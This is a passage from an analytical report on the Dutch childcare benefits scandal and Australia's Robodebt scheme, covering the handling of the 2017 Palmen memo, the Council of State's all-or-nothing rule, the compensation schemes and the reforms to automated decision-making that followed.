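On 8 March 2017 the Council of State ruled in favour of parents in the CAF-11 case. It held that the Benefits Office had acted carelessly and broken the rules on suspending payments. Within days Sandra Palmen, who coordinated legal and technical questions at the office, wrote a memo to its management team. She called the office's conduct reprehensible (*laakbaar*) and advised it to compensate the parents through a settlement.

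According to answers the government later gave the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, an away day on 14 March led the managers to look again at how their teams decided cases. They also set up a working group on compensation and held talks with a lawyer for some of the parents. But they did not pay compensation, and nobody told Wiebes about the memo.

PwC later reconstructed what had happened to Palmen's memo. In July 2019 the broadcaster RTL Nieuws used the Dutch freedom of information law to request documents including all memos about CAF addressed to the junior finance minister. The reply did not include Palmen's memo. She had addressed it to her managers, not the minister, so an official could have argued that the request did not cover it. RTL could not have known that the most critical advice had never reached the minister.

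In March 2020 a tax official reported that he or a colleague had shown the memo to the government's auditors, who decided it fell outside their investigation. The auditors told PwC that the memo contained nothing new about when senior officials and ministers had learned of the problems. That may be right, but the memo also showed that the office's legal adviser had recommended compensation three years earlier, and this information would have been useful to the parents.

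MPs received part of the memo on 20 October 2020 and the full text on 4 December, according to *Aanbieding onderzoek PwC* (2021), the letter that accompanied PwC's findings. The full text arrived eight days after the parliamentary committee's last public hearing. In *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt (Omtzigt) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Omtzigt and Van Huffelen, 2021), the MP Pieter Omtzigt complained that officials had kept the memo from almost everyone for two and a half years.

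If the managers had followed Palmen's advice in 2017, the CAF-11 parents would have avoided more than two years of further dispute. Other parents would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule, which the court had not criticised. But a settlement would have been hard to explain without admitting that the office had treated a whole group unlawfully, and that might have led to questions about other groups.

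### Outside pressure

In August 2017, the National Ombudsman's investigators published *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), their findings on 232 CAF-11 families. The Ombudsman recommended an apology and some compensation. Wiebes now knew that his department had unlawfully stopped payments to a whole group and had been far too slow to deal with their objections.

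On 8 September Wiebes's officials sent him a note about the legal consequences of apologising, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang de juridische gevolgen van excuses aan burgers* (2017). Six days later, in reply to written questions from Omtzigt, Wiebes said there was no sign that the parents had suffered unnecessary harm. In 2020 he told the parliamentary committee under oath that this answer had been "idiotic".

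Menno Snel took over from Wiebes in October. The tax administration (Belastingdienst) sent its formal response, *Uw rapport "Geen powerplay maar fair play"* (2017), on 7 November, and Snel forwarded it to parliament three days later in *Kinderopvang* (2017). His officials had told him that the investigation had begun on good grounds and that the office had changed its methods in 2016. Parents who turned out to be entitled to the benefit could receive an apology. They had to ask for damages individually, although the office had stopped the whole group's payments at once.

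The Ombudsman tried again after another ruling by the Council of State, Nextens reported. The court had found that a family could not pay for childcare from September to December 2014 because the office had suddenly stopped the family's benefit. The office had then used those unpaid months as a reason to reclaim the money. The Ombudsman asked Snel to find a solution for all the families, now 235 by his count.

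The parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, continued to litigate, and Trouw and RTL Nieuws reported on the affair. Omtzigt and Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party, who later sat on the parliamentary committee, repeatedly questioned the government. Omtzigt's party, the Christian Democrats, had joined the coalition in October 2017, so he was challenging ministers his party supported. In a Tweede Kamer debate in the 2018–19 session, an MP said it had taken six sets of questions, two ombudsmen's reports and a cancelled debate before the tax administration apologised.

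Part of the problem was the information ministries gave MPs, which the parliamentary committee found was repeatedly late, incomplete or incorrect. In several cases, officials had decided what to disclose based on the legal or political outcome they wanted. They also often withheld documents under a legal exemption for civil servants' "personal policy views", which the committee thought they applied too broadly. It added that record-keeping was poor and that ministers themselves struggled to get a clear account of what the Benefits Office had done.

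Snel began to doubt in March 2019 that CAF-11 was an isolated case. On 4 June he and the head of the tax administration realised that staff had wrongly treated the CAF-11 parents as potential fraudsters from the start. That summer he learned that the office was still using forced collection against parents in other CAF cases. His predecessors could say with some justification that nobody had told them how the office worked, but Snel had been told when he agreed to let the collection continue. He paused it only in early November, after pressure from parliament.

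### Why the Council of State upheld the rule

Parents could first object to a decision at the Benefits Office itself, then appeal to a district court and finally to the Council of State. Between 2008 and 2020 the Council ruled in 1,591 childcare benefit cases. About 1,000 of them concerned parents whose entitlement the office had set at zero.

Raad van State's review traces the strict line to the first cases, in 2011 and 2012, in which parents typically could not show that they had paid for any childcare. In one case they could account for only €1,600 of €60,000. The judges also knew that parliament had refused to include a hardship clause. A strict reading produced an acceptable result in these cases, and the Council committed itself to that reading before it had seen many other cases.

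From late 2012 it applied the same reading to parents who had paid most of their costs but not their own contribution. The Benefits Office argued that if it reclaimed only the contribution, parents would have no financial reason to pay it. The argument has some force, as an invented example shows. A parent receives €10,000 in benefit and has to contribute €2,000. If she deliberately keeps the €2,000 and would have to repay only that amount if caught, she gains on average unless she is certain to be caught. If she would have to repay the full €10,000, she loses on average once her chance of being caught exceeds 20%.

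But a penalty cannot deter someone from losing a bank statement. The office could have fined parents who had cheated, but only by showing that they were at fault. The all-or-nothing rule let it impose something close to a fine without having to show fault.

Some lower court judges disagreed with the Council. The district court in Rotterdam was already scaling the benefit to what parents had paid, and explained its reasons in a letter to the Council. Judges from both levels discussed the letter at an informal meeting in February 2014. The Council never replied to the letter or addressed Rotterdam's arguments in its rulings, and later called this a missed opportunity.

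Bolhuis (2021) writes in *Mens of computer* that only a small minority of judges, mainly in Rotterdam and The Hague, departed from the strict line. The others saw little room to do so, even when they thought the outcome was disproportionate. The district courts acknowledged this in their own review in October 2021.

Many disputes never reached a judgment. Parents withdrew 21.2% of appeals to the district courts before the hearing and another 5.1% at or after it, according to figures from that review cited by Schuurmans (2021). Some parents may have withdrawn because the office had corrected its decision, so we cannot tell from these figures how many gave up.

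### What the judges did not know

When judges asked at hearings how parents would cope with a large debt, the office's representatives always answered that parents could get a personal two-year payment plan, unless the debt resulted from their own intent or gross negligence.

In late 2019 officials told Snel that, in their experience, they had used the exception for intent or gross negligence to refuse about two-thirds of requests for such plans. A judge who heard the standard answer could still believe that most parents would be out of trouble in two years. Even parents who got a plan could be left short of money, because the office ignored some of their other debts when it calculated what they could afford. Disputes about collection went to the civil courts, so the judges who approved the debts rarely saw what happened next.

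The Council still had enough information to be concerned. By 2015 the gaps in parents' payments were becoming smaller. In one widely cited case, a parent had to repay thousands of euros because €190 was unaccounted for, though the Council's working group added some qualifications to that example. The Council's judges discussed the strict line at length in 2014 and 2016. Some later said that colleagues had emphasized consistent rulings so much that it was hard to express discontent with the result in a particular case.

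The judges were also caught in what the review calls a legal trap of their own making. Dutch judges apply the principle of proportionality, which requires that a decision's harm not be excessive relative to its purpose, but under the prevailing doctrine they cannot use it to override an act of parliament. The Council had read the childcare act as giving a parent no entitlement if she had not paid in full, which left no discretion to which proportionality could apply. To apply the principle, the Council had to read the act differently, which it did not do until 2019.

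In the meantime, the Council eased the rule's effects in some cases. In 2016 it held that the office could not reclaim the benefit over rounding differences, or if it had left a parent's documents untouched for at least three years. From 2015 its judges also steered about 100 cases to a settlement. This helped those families, but the Council did not record the settlements or tell the district courts about them, and it now thinks the settlements had kept it from dealing with the rule itself. When the Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the CAF-11 families, the Council did not think the criticism applied to it, since it had already ruled in those families' favour.

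### The reversal of October 2019

On 23 October 2019 the Council gave two rulings that ended the all-or-nothing rule. The first required the Benefits Office to apply proportionality when it determined a parent's entitlement, and the second required it to do so when it decided how much to reclaim. The Council also made it possible for parents who had lost earlier cases to ask the office to reconsider those cases.

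Snel and Van Ark had decided two weeks earlier to work out a system that would scale the benefit to the costs parents had paid. The government introduced the change by decree on 25 December, without needing a new act of parliament, so it is hard to argue that the law had prevented ministers from acting sooner. The Council's earlier rulings had discouraged them, however, and a more lenient ruling in April 2019 had made the change look safer.

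The head of the Council's judicial division, Van Ettekoven, at first defended its record. When the parliamentary committee said that the administrative courts had helped keep the harsh practice going, he called it distinctly unusual for a committee of MPs to judge the highest court's legal reasoning. Ten months later, in November 2021, he published the Council's review. It concluded that the Council should have changed course earlier and had failed to give parents the protection they could expect, and the Council apologised.

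The review names several causes and does not claim that any one of them was decisive. It notes that legal scholars had not criticised the strict line before October 2019 either, but does not treat this as an excuse. It adds that an earlier reversal would not have helped everyone. Parents who could not account for any of the money would still have had to repay all of it, and the couple in one of the October 2019 cases would still have had to repay about half of their 2015 benefit.

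### The inquiries and the resignation

In May 2019 the government appointed an advisory committee under Piet Hein Donner, who had led the Council of State as its vice-president until 2018. That November the committee found institutional bias in the CAF-11 case, meaning that the office had approached the parents with a fixed suspicion. This finding went further than the Ombudsman's complaint about unfair treatment. In March 2020 the committee and the government's auditors showed that the problems extended to other cases and that the rules had been too harsh. The cabinet then agreed to compensate parents harmed by these problems or by the rules.

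The parliamentary committee examined who was responsible, and questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in November 2020. In *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, its chair, Van Dam (2020), said that ministers and officials had had several opportunities since the benefit began to prevent, reduce or repair the harm. The committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax administration. MPs had told it not to investigate the blacklists or the risk profiles that used nationality, so its report contains little about discrimination.

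The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Its response to the report, quoted in a later letter to the Tweede Kamer, called the affair a "black page" in the history of Dutch government. The resignation had limited practical effect, since elections were due in two months and the ministers stayed on as caretakers. The Tweede Kamer's *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021) records the debate four days after the resignation, in which one MP objected to blaming only Prime Minister Mark Rutte, because the committee had not concluded that one man was responsible.

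The Tweede Kamer then held a wider inquiry into anti-fraud policy and public services, the *Parlementaire enquête fraudebeleid en dienstverlening* (2024). Its report of 26 February 2024, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), treated the affair as part of a broader failure. *Vragen van het lid Stultiens (GroenLinks-PvdA) aan de Minister-President* (Stultiens and Van Hijum, 2024), a parliamentary question, summarises the report's warning that another benefits scandal could happen tomorrow. The outgoing cabinet left the substantive response to its successor, which sent one to the Tweede Kamer that December.

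Ministers faced political consequences. Snel resigned in December 2019. In January 2021 Asscher gave up the leadership of the Labour Party, and Wiebes, by then minister of economic affairs, left office immediately. The Ministry of Finance reported the tax administration to prosecutors in May 2020 over possible discrimination and extortion by officials, but the Public Prosecution Service decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation. No minister or official is known to have been convicted over the affair, and the data regulator fined the tax administration, not individuals.

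### How much does each explanation account for?

Political pressure against fraud helps explain why the office became so harsh. Rutte conceded in his testimony that his ministerial committee's emphasis on tough action might have made staff feel they could cross lines. The committee told parliament in late 2013 that the state should distinguish fraud from honest mistakes and act proportionately, but it had almost no influence on a practice already under way. Pressure explains less of the delay after 2017, when the Ombudsman showed that the parents in a prominent "fraud" case had been treated unlawfully.

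The courts' deference to the Benefits Office seems to be the most important reason the all-or-nothing rule lasted. That deference made one possible reading of the law the only permitted one and gave officials an answer to every complaint. Ministers waited for the courts, and the courts looked to parliament's refusal to add a hardship clause. Either ministers or the courts could have adopted the proportional reading earlier than 2019, when both accepted it.

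Withheld information better explains why the CAF-11 parents waited so long for redress. Officials kept Palmen's memo from the minister, and the office's reassurances about payment plans misled the judges. But ministers could have learned more by asking. Weekers, Wiebes and Asscher all knew that some parents faced very large demands, and Snel at first did not ask whether CAF-11 was typical.

Discrimination's contribution to the delay is harder to determine. The data regulator found that the office had used nationality unlawfully, and this affected whom it checked. Discrimination may also have made officials less willing to believe the parents who complained. The CAF teams' weekly reports show that some staff thought parents were unlikely to be acting in good faith, but not whether nationality was the reason.

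Automated selection explains very little of the delay. The warnings about Appelbloesem, De Parel and CAF-11 all concerned parents at suspect agencies, and judges who upheld the all-or-nothing rule did so whether or not a computer had selected the file. Secrecy did protect the risk model, because parents did not know that the office was scoring them. According to the Council's review, none of them complained about risk profiles on appeal, so the highest court never examined the practice. If a parent had won on that point, the office might have stopped using the model earlier, but the all-or-nothing rule would still have stood.

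## What harm was done, and has it been repaired?

The Australian government has refunded nearly all of the roughly $751 million it collected using averaged incomes, and is due to finish paying a second round of compensation in 2028. The Dutch government decided in 2020 to compensate parents and has paid about 44,000 of them. It may have paid nearly half of those parents by mistake, while thousands of other people are still waiting for help.

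### How many people did Robodebt affect?

Published totals range from 381,000 to 648,000 people because they cover different groups. Murphy distinguished the groups when he approved the first class action settlement in 2021:

| People | Who they were |
|---|---|
| 648,000 | Everyone in the class action |
| 433,000 | Members with debts based on averaging, worth at least $1.763 billion in total |
| 381,000 | Those among the 433,000 who had repaid all or part of such a debt |
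| 13,000 | Other members who had paid more than they really owed |
| 202,000 | Members with debts that DHS had assessed from payslips, bank statements and similar evidence |

The best estimate is that 433,000 people received an unlawful debt. Some of them, including Deanna Amato, had been overpaid in some fortnights, but nobody can tell how many without recalculating each debt from actual earnings. The Ombudsman's figure of 525,648 is higher because he counted debts, and one person could have several.

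The dollar totals are harder to compare. The New Daily's *'Gross betrayal'* put the 2020 settlement at $1.2 billion, but only the compensation was new money for the victims. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* breaks the total into roughly $720 million in refunds, $400 million in demands that the government dropped, and $112 million in compensation.

The New Daily (2026) put the cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The cancelled debts and the two settlements total about that much, so the figure probably includes around $1 billion in debts that nobody ever paid. Cancelling a false debt is a great relief to the person who received it, but the government loses only money it had no right to collect.

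### Debt, illness and suicide

Many Australians borrowed to pay their Robodebt bills. The Royal Commission found that people had taken out loans, used credit cards or drawn down their superannuation (retirement savings), Information Age reported. A refund returned the amount of the debt, but someone who had put $3,000 on a credit card had also paid interest and might have missed rent.

The evidence on mental health comes largely from what people told the courts and the Royal Commission. Many of the 680 class action members who filed objections to the 2021 settlement described serious anxiety, suicidal thoughts, or shame at being called welfare cheats. People who objected probably suffered more than most, so their accounts show how bad the harm could be but not how common it was.

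The Royal Commission found that at least three known suicides resulted from Robodebt and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind", according to the BBC's *Robodebt*. Rhys Cauzzo, aged 28, was one of the dead. In the weeks before he died in January 2017, debt collectors sent him six letters, phoned him 13 times and texted him about a debt of $17,000. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government later reduced the debt to zero and refunded it.

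A suicide rarely has a single cause, so the number of deaths among people with a debt would not show how many the debt had helped to cause. Under the 2026 class action settlement, relatives and others close to someone who died can claim if a Robodebt "materially contributed" to the death, even if there were other causes. Beach wrote that there were many documented deaths connected to the debts.

There is no reliable count of deaths linked to Robodebt, and the departments did little at the time to establish one. Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that individual deaths may have led to internal reviews, but that neither department then reviewed the scheme as a whole.

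Dutch parents reported similar damage. Some lost their homes or jobs, and the large repayment demands led to serious money problems and divorces. Elianne Zijlstra, a professor at the University of Groningen who studies children's rights, pointed out that stress and a broken relationship can in turn leave people unable to pay their bills (EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing*). A divorce may therefore be both a result of the debt and a reason the family couldn't recover from it.

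It is hard to know how much of this harm would have happened anyway, because the Benefits Office's checks fell heavily on single parents and low-income families, who are more likely than others to have debts. To measure the effect of reclaiming benefits, researchers have to compare families who had to repay with similar families who kept their benefit.

### Dutch children placed in care

In 2022, Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, compared families affected by the scandal with similar families. It found no sign that the scandal had made child protection measures, which include placing a child in care, more likely for the affected families as a group.

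The Hamer committee, which investigated the placement of children outside their homes, concluded in 2025 that the benefits scandal had played a large role in many of these placements. Parents got into serious financial trouble, stress at home rose, and youth care agencies often decided that the children would be better off elsewhere.

Both findings could be right. Statistics Netherlands looked for a difference between groups, and a group average can hide serious harm to a minority of families. The committee examined how children came to be removed from affected families. It could find that debt had contributed to many of these removals even if similar families lost their children about as often for other reasons.

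An effect would also be harder to detect if many of the parents whom officials recognised as victims had not been harmed. In a hypothetical case, 2% of comparable families have a child placed in care, and the affair raised this to 3% among the families it harmed. If 45% of the recognised parents were not victims, the rate for the whole group would be 2.55%, and a comparison would show just over half the true effect.

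The number of children from affected families who were placed in care is also uncertain. Nieuws.nl's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026) gives more than 2,000, while EenVandaag cites recent estimates of nearly 5,000, of whom only 5% returned to their parents. Such a total can rise when the state recognises more parents as victims or when researchers include more years. Both figures include some children who would have been placed in care anyway, so neither shows how many were removed because of the affair.

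Only a review of a child's file could show what happened to that child. About 300 of the children wrote to parliament asking for this, and researchers at Groningen have had a plan ready since 2022. On 25 September 2026 the cabinet said it would start reassessing files at the request of parents and young people, and would apologise to the children in January. The junior justice minister, Claudia van Bruggen, has been considering a trial on a small number of files. Zijlstra objects that after such a breach of trust the state cannot review some children's cases and leave out others.

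### Refunds and the first Australian settlement

The Australian government could refund people without waiting for them to apply, because it had records of what each person had paid. By the time of the 2021 settlement, it had returned $707.9 million and promised the rest.

The $112 million Robodebt settlement mainly compensated people for the time they had been without their money. Since the government was already making refunds, Murphy thought the remaining claims largely concerned interest. He considered the negligence claims weak and the prospects of damages for distress very uncertain.

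After $8.4 million in legal costs, the settlement averaged roughly $260 for each of the 394,000 people eligible for a share. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, 54% of recipients received under $300 and a quarter received under $50. These amounts are somewhat reasonable as interest on small debts, but they are little compensation for months of calls from a debt collector.

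### The settlement of 2025

Two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied in September 2024 to appeal against the first settlement, using documents that the Royal Commission had made public. The government settled with them in 2025, before the appeal was due to be heard. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland called the new settlement the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026.

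The Australian government will pay up to $548.5 million: $475 million in compensation, up to $13.5 million for legal costs, and up to $60 million for assessing the claims and making the payments. A company that helped fund the appeal receives $35 million of the compensation. After that and some smaller deductions, about $440 million remains.

Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment:

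| | Fixed payment | Individual assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $1,750 for most people who had repaid money on an unlawful debt, and $1,000 for others who can show a loss | Depends on the loss, with limits of $20,000 for some kinds of distress and $50,000 for psychiatric illness |
| Evidence | None for the $1,750 payment | Details of the loss and supporting documents |
| Expected payment | October 2026 to March 2027 | From mid-2028 |

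The dates come from Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. There is no individual limit on compensation for economic losses or on aggravated damages, which compensate for especially insulting treatment. If the money runs short, everyone with an individual assessment will receive the same proportion of their award, but Beach had evidence that they would probably get close to the full amount.

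Someone who paid $600 in interest on a loan to settle a false debt would do better to take the fixed payment of $1,750 now than to have the loan assessed. A person who became seriously ill may be entitled to far more, but has to find medical records from up to a decade ago. One objector argued that people in severe hardship had often been unable to seek medical help, so the settlement required them to prove harm from the period when they could least document it. Claimants without evidence can still take the fixed payment if they had repaid money.

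People also had to register for the new settlement, unlike the first one. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that about 125,000 people would share the money. At least 446,000 belonged to groups that could claim, so no more than about 28% of them will be paid. Some of the rest may have decided that $1,000 wasn't worth the trouble, missed the notice, or stopped trusting letters about Robodebt.

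### Keeping the payments whole

In September 2026 the government announced that it would exempt the new payments from tax, from the income test for benefits and from rules that let agencies recover costs from compensation. Without the income test exemption, a payment could reduce the recipient's benefit. At the 2017 Newstart rates used earlier, a $1,750 payment counted as income in a single fortnight would have reduced that fortnight's benefit to zero.

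Parliament may not pass the tax exemption for Robodebt compensation until after many people have received their money. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* gives the end of the 2026–27 financial year as the target for that legislation and says the changes to social security law will come first. Services Australia has already told recipients that they won't have to pay tax on the payment or report it as income. They must still report changes in their savings and assets, which can affect their benefits.

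### Did Robodebt save money?

The government expected Robodebt to save $4.7 billion, but it saved $406 million, according to the Royal Commission's findings as AAP News reported them. The $4.7 billion is well above the $1.7 billion for the original 2015 package, probably because the government extended the scheme in later budgets.

The Commission estimated that the government spent $971.4 million on setting up, running and winding back the scheme. After the savings, the net cost was about $565.2 million, according to the passage the minister quotes in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The government therefore spent about $2.40 for every dollar it saved.

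That estimate dates from 2023. If the government pays the full amount of the new settlement, the net cost will rise to more than $1.1 billion. Neither figure includes what recipients spent on loans and documents, or the value of their time.

### How the Dutch repair works

The Dutch government expected several thousand victims when it decided to compensate parents in 2020. It offered each recognised parent a flat payment of at least €30,000, and 44,000 people eventually received compensation. IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid* uses another common figure, 26,000 families, which refers to parents whom the tax office falsely accused of fraud.

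Neither number is a reliable count of the parents the state treated unjustly. Some wronged parents may never have applied for compensation, and officials may have accepted claims from some parents who didn't qualify. A reliable total for money wrongly reclaimed would be even harder to calculate for the Netherlands than for Australia, because officials would have to work out what each parent should have repaid under a proportional rule.

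Parents could at first get €30,000, whether they had lost €3,000 or their house. Those with losses above €30,000 can then claim additional damages. About 80% of affected parents have chosen to do this through the Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH), a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien that documents each case through personal interviews. In 2026 the wait at SGH was 180 days, compared with 45 days through the government's online route.

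Sandra Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo on CAF-11, is now the junior minister in charge. She has told the foundation SGH to raise its output from 300 to 675 files a month. Processing a file for each of the 44,000 recognised parents would take SGH about 12 years at the old rate and five and a half at the new one. Not all of them will have a file there, but the calculation shows why parliamentary inquiries have warned that the whole recovery could take 15 to 20 years.

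Municipalities provide a third kind of help, known as broad support. More than 4,000 people were on waiting lists for it in 2026. In Amsterdam, the average wait was nine months for parents and 15 months for children and young people. Broad support cost €300 million in 2025, €100 million more than expected.

The ministry had planned to close these municipal schemes by September 2027. In October 2026 the cabinet sent parliament a bill that would keep the support available until at least 2030, according to *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026). The bill would also set out the steps and deadlines for municipalities and parents, and give parents who have moved abroad the same conditions as those in the Netherlands.

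### Did half the money go to the wrong parents?

On 15 June 2026 NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents had not been victims. NRC based this claim on interviews with seven people closely involved in the recovery operation and on internal emails and memos, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

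The dispute concerns "stop letters", which told parents that the tax office was going to end their benefit. The government decided that parents who had received no such letter were victims of bias by the tax office, because they had been denied a chance to respond. But officials had warned from the beginning that, according to records, many of the parents counted as victims on this basis had received a letter, and often earlier messages too.

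NRC's sources said successive junior ministers knew about the records but stopped officials from using them. The politicians and senior officials feared that people would accuse the state of treating parents unfairly again. They assumed the records were incomplete or irrelevant without examining them.

The ministry did not explicitly deny the findings, but replied that nobody could reach a well-founded conclusion about the number without reassessing every file. It also said the government had given priority to the parents' own accounts because of a "widely shared assumption" at the start that the letter records were incomplete.

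NRC's evidence that the mistakes were widespread is strong. Earlier in 2026 the government's own auditors confirmed that the records existed and saw no reason to doubt their accuracy. The figure of 20,000 is less certain, because it comes from people inside the operation rather than a review of all the files. Amato's case shows that a record of a letter does not prove it arrived. A parent who did receive a letter could still have suffered under the all-or-nothing rule, even if officials recognised her for the wrong reason.

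If NRC is right, the mistaken payments total at least €600 million. The cabinet does not plan to reclaim the money or find out how much it paid in error, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Parents who were paid by mistake can still apply for additional damages. NRC found that the mistakes had delayed help for people the state had wronged.

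### Fast payments or accurate ones

A flat payment gets money to people quickly and spares them another demand for old documents. It also gives the same amount to people with very different losses, and sometimes pays people who have lost nothing. If a share *q* of applicants are not entitled to a flat payment *F*, a check that would identify them saves money whenever its cost per applicant, *c*, is low enough:

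$$c<qF$$

On NRC's figures, a perfect check would have prevented about 45% of the €30,000 payments, making it worth up to about €13,600 per parent. If 10% of the people who received Australia's $1,750 payment had suffered no loss, a check would have been worth only $175 per recipient. Examining every claim therefore makes less sense when the payment is small.

But no check is perfect, and the formula leaves out the harm to real victims who are turned away. If 24,000 of the Dutch parents were victims and the check wrongly rejected 5% of them, the state would refuse 1,200 people it had already wronged. For years the Benefits Office had lost documents and treated gaps in the paperwork as proof against parents, so it was reasonable in 2020 to give them the benefit of the doubt.

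But officials could have checked whether the letter records were reliable by comparing them with the parents' own papers in a few hundred files. If the records were reliable, staff could have used them to pick out doubtful applications and asked those parents for their side of the story before deciding. This would have taken some time, but much less than fully assessing each family's losses. The government could therefore probably have avoided many of the mistaken payments without making every parent prove her case again.

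Australia had an easier starting point than the Netherlands, because a record that someone had repaid a debt calculated by income averaging was enough to prove that the government had taken the money unlawfully. The government could therefore make refunds and leave the harder questions about illness and distress to a separate process. The people with the worst injuries still have to wait the longest. Someone who became ill after a debt notice in 2016 may not receive an individual payment until 2028.

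## What rules have changed, and has the practice stopped?

Income averaging and the all-or-nothing rule ended in late 2019, but the general rules for automated decisions have changed much less. By November 2026 Australia had neither the law nor the audit body the Royal Commission proposed. The Netherlands had softened its repayment rules, but its new safeguards against biased selection were mostly voluntary.

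### Australia's missing law

In recommendation 17.1, the Royal Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated services. It said that where departments automate decisions, people should have a clear path to review, websites should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. In recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and bias.

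The Commission only asked the government to "consider" a law on automated decision-making and an audit body, so ministers could accept both recommendations without promising to create either. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that they accepted 56 recommendations outright or in principle, and agreed to consider these two reforms.

The Attorney-General's Department then consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, according to its summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of work on a framework, which iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* described as one of five AI safety priorities. The department had still not announced a date for a draft by early November, according to an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tin Tức (2026) about a new study by the Centre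 for Public Integrity, an Australian research body. The centre called for compulsory audits and an independent watchdog, much as the Royal Commission had done three years earlier.

Government lawyers have tightened one rule in the meantime. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal bills, advises in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a computer system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under an act. Officials seeking this authority must consult the Attorney-General's Department before they instruct the drafters. This should raise legal questions earlier, but it would probably not have stopped Robodebt. DHS told Cabinet that it needed no new legislation, so there was no bill to draft, and social security law already let computer programs make decisions.

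Few agencies tell the public which decisions they automate. The Information Commissioner's staff checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to use automated decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reported that only four disclosed using them, nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they used them, and ten did not mention them. Some of the other 19 may not automate any decisions, but the public can't tell which from the websites.

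The independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 to make such disclosure compulsory. It would also provide human oversight of high-risk decisions and a right to fast review, according to her page *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). A summary by the parliamentary tracking site OPAX (2026) says the bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements. The site lists no stage after the day of introduction. According to a press article reproduced by Kate Chaney MP (2026), the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was developing its own safeguards.

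While that work continues, the government has extended automation elsewhere. In November 2025 the health department made it compulsory to use an assessment tool to set a person's level of aged care funding. Human assessors collected the information but could not override the result, and some people whose health had worsened were assigned less support. iTnews reported that the department received 834 requests for internal review. The government later allowed some corrections, but Chaney objected that they covered only "clearly incorrect" results.

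A bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, goes further by letting computers make "evaluative determinations", or decisions involving discretion or judgement. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, objected that the bill had few safeguards for such a sensitive area. Weisenberger (2026), in *Robodebt encore?*, reported in August that the bill had passed a vote with dozens of politicians absent. A computer's judgement about disability support could be wrong even if it had a clear legal basis, which Robodebt's simple averaging formula lacked.

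### Income apportionment

Soon after Robodebt ended, tribunal members and a senator began to question another way of spreading income, called income apportionment. Centrelink divided the pay on a payslip evenly over the days it covered, even if those days fell in two Centrelink fortnights. It did this when the payslip did not show which days someone had worked.

*Lessons in lawfulness*, by the Commonwealth Ombudsman (Anderson, 2023), gives the example of a casual worker whose $1,400 payslip covers the second week of one Centrelink fortnight and the first week of the next. She earned $1,120 in the first fortnight and $280 in the second, but apportionment puts $700 in each. At the 2017 Newstart rates used earlier, she was entitled to nothing in the first fortnight and $448.20 in the second. With $700 in each, she appears entitled to $196.20 per fortnight, or $392.40 in total. If Centrelink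 paid her correctly, apportionment creates a false debt of $55.80.

The error has the same cause as the much larger ones under Robodebt, since apportionment moves earnings from a fortnight when they no longer reduce her benefit into one when they do. But apportionment can move earnings only within one pay period, typically a week to a month, while Robodebt's averaging could move wages from July into a claim made the following May.

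The scale was still large because the practice dated back to at least 1991. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025) estimates that it may have affected 5.5 million debts, held by about 3 million people and worth $4.4 billion. The average debt was therefore $800, only part of which was due to the error. In the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*, ministers said the median debt was $330 and the average age of the debts was 19 years.

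Anderson found that the agencies had misunderstood the law, unlike the officials who went ahead with Robodebt after receiving advice that it needed legislation. But the agencies were slow to deal with the mistake. A senator raised the problem in October 2020, but they did not offer the Ombudsman a briefing until January 2023, although his office had been investigating complaints about the delays it caused. They paused many reviews in 2021 but kept recovering affected debts until October 2023.

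The mistake also affected criminal cases. The government contacted 159 people whose prosecutions relied on affected debts, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 16, 2025-26* (2025). In November 2023, two people convicted in affected cases were serving custodial sentences. They may still have been guilty, since a wrong amount doesn't prove that someone reported honestly, but a court needs the right figure to judge how much they took.

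### The Chaplin case

Matthew Chaplin received $2,804.02 in youth allowance between July 2014 and June 2015 while he worked casual shifts at a grocery store. He under-reported his pay by giving the amount after tax instead of before tax. His payslips gave his weekly hours but not the days, and his pay weeks did not match his benefit fortnights. Chaplin argued that if officials could not tell when he had earned the money, they could not count it at all.

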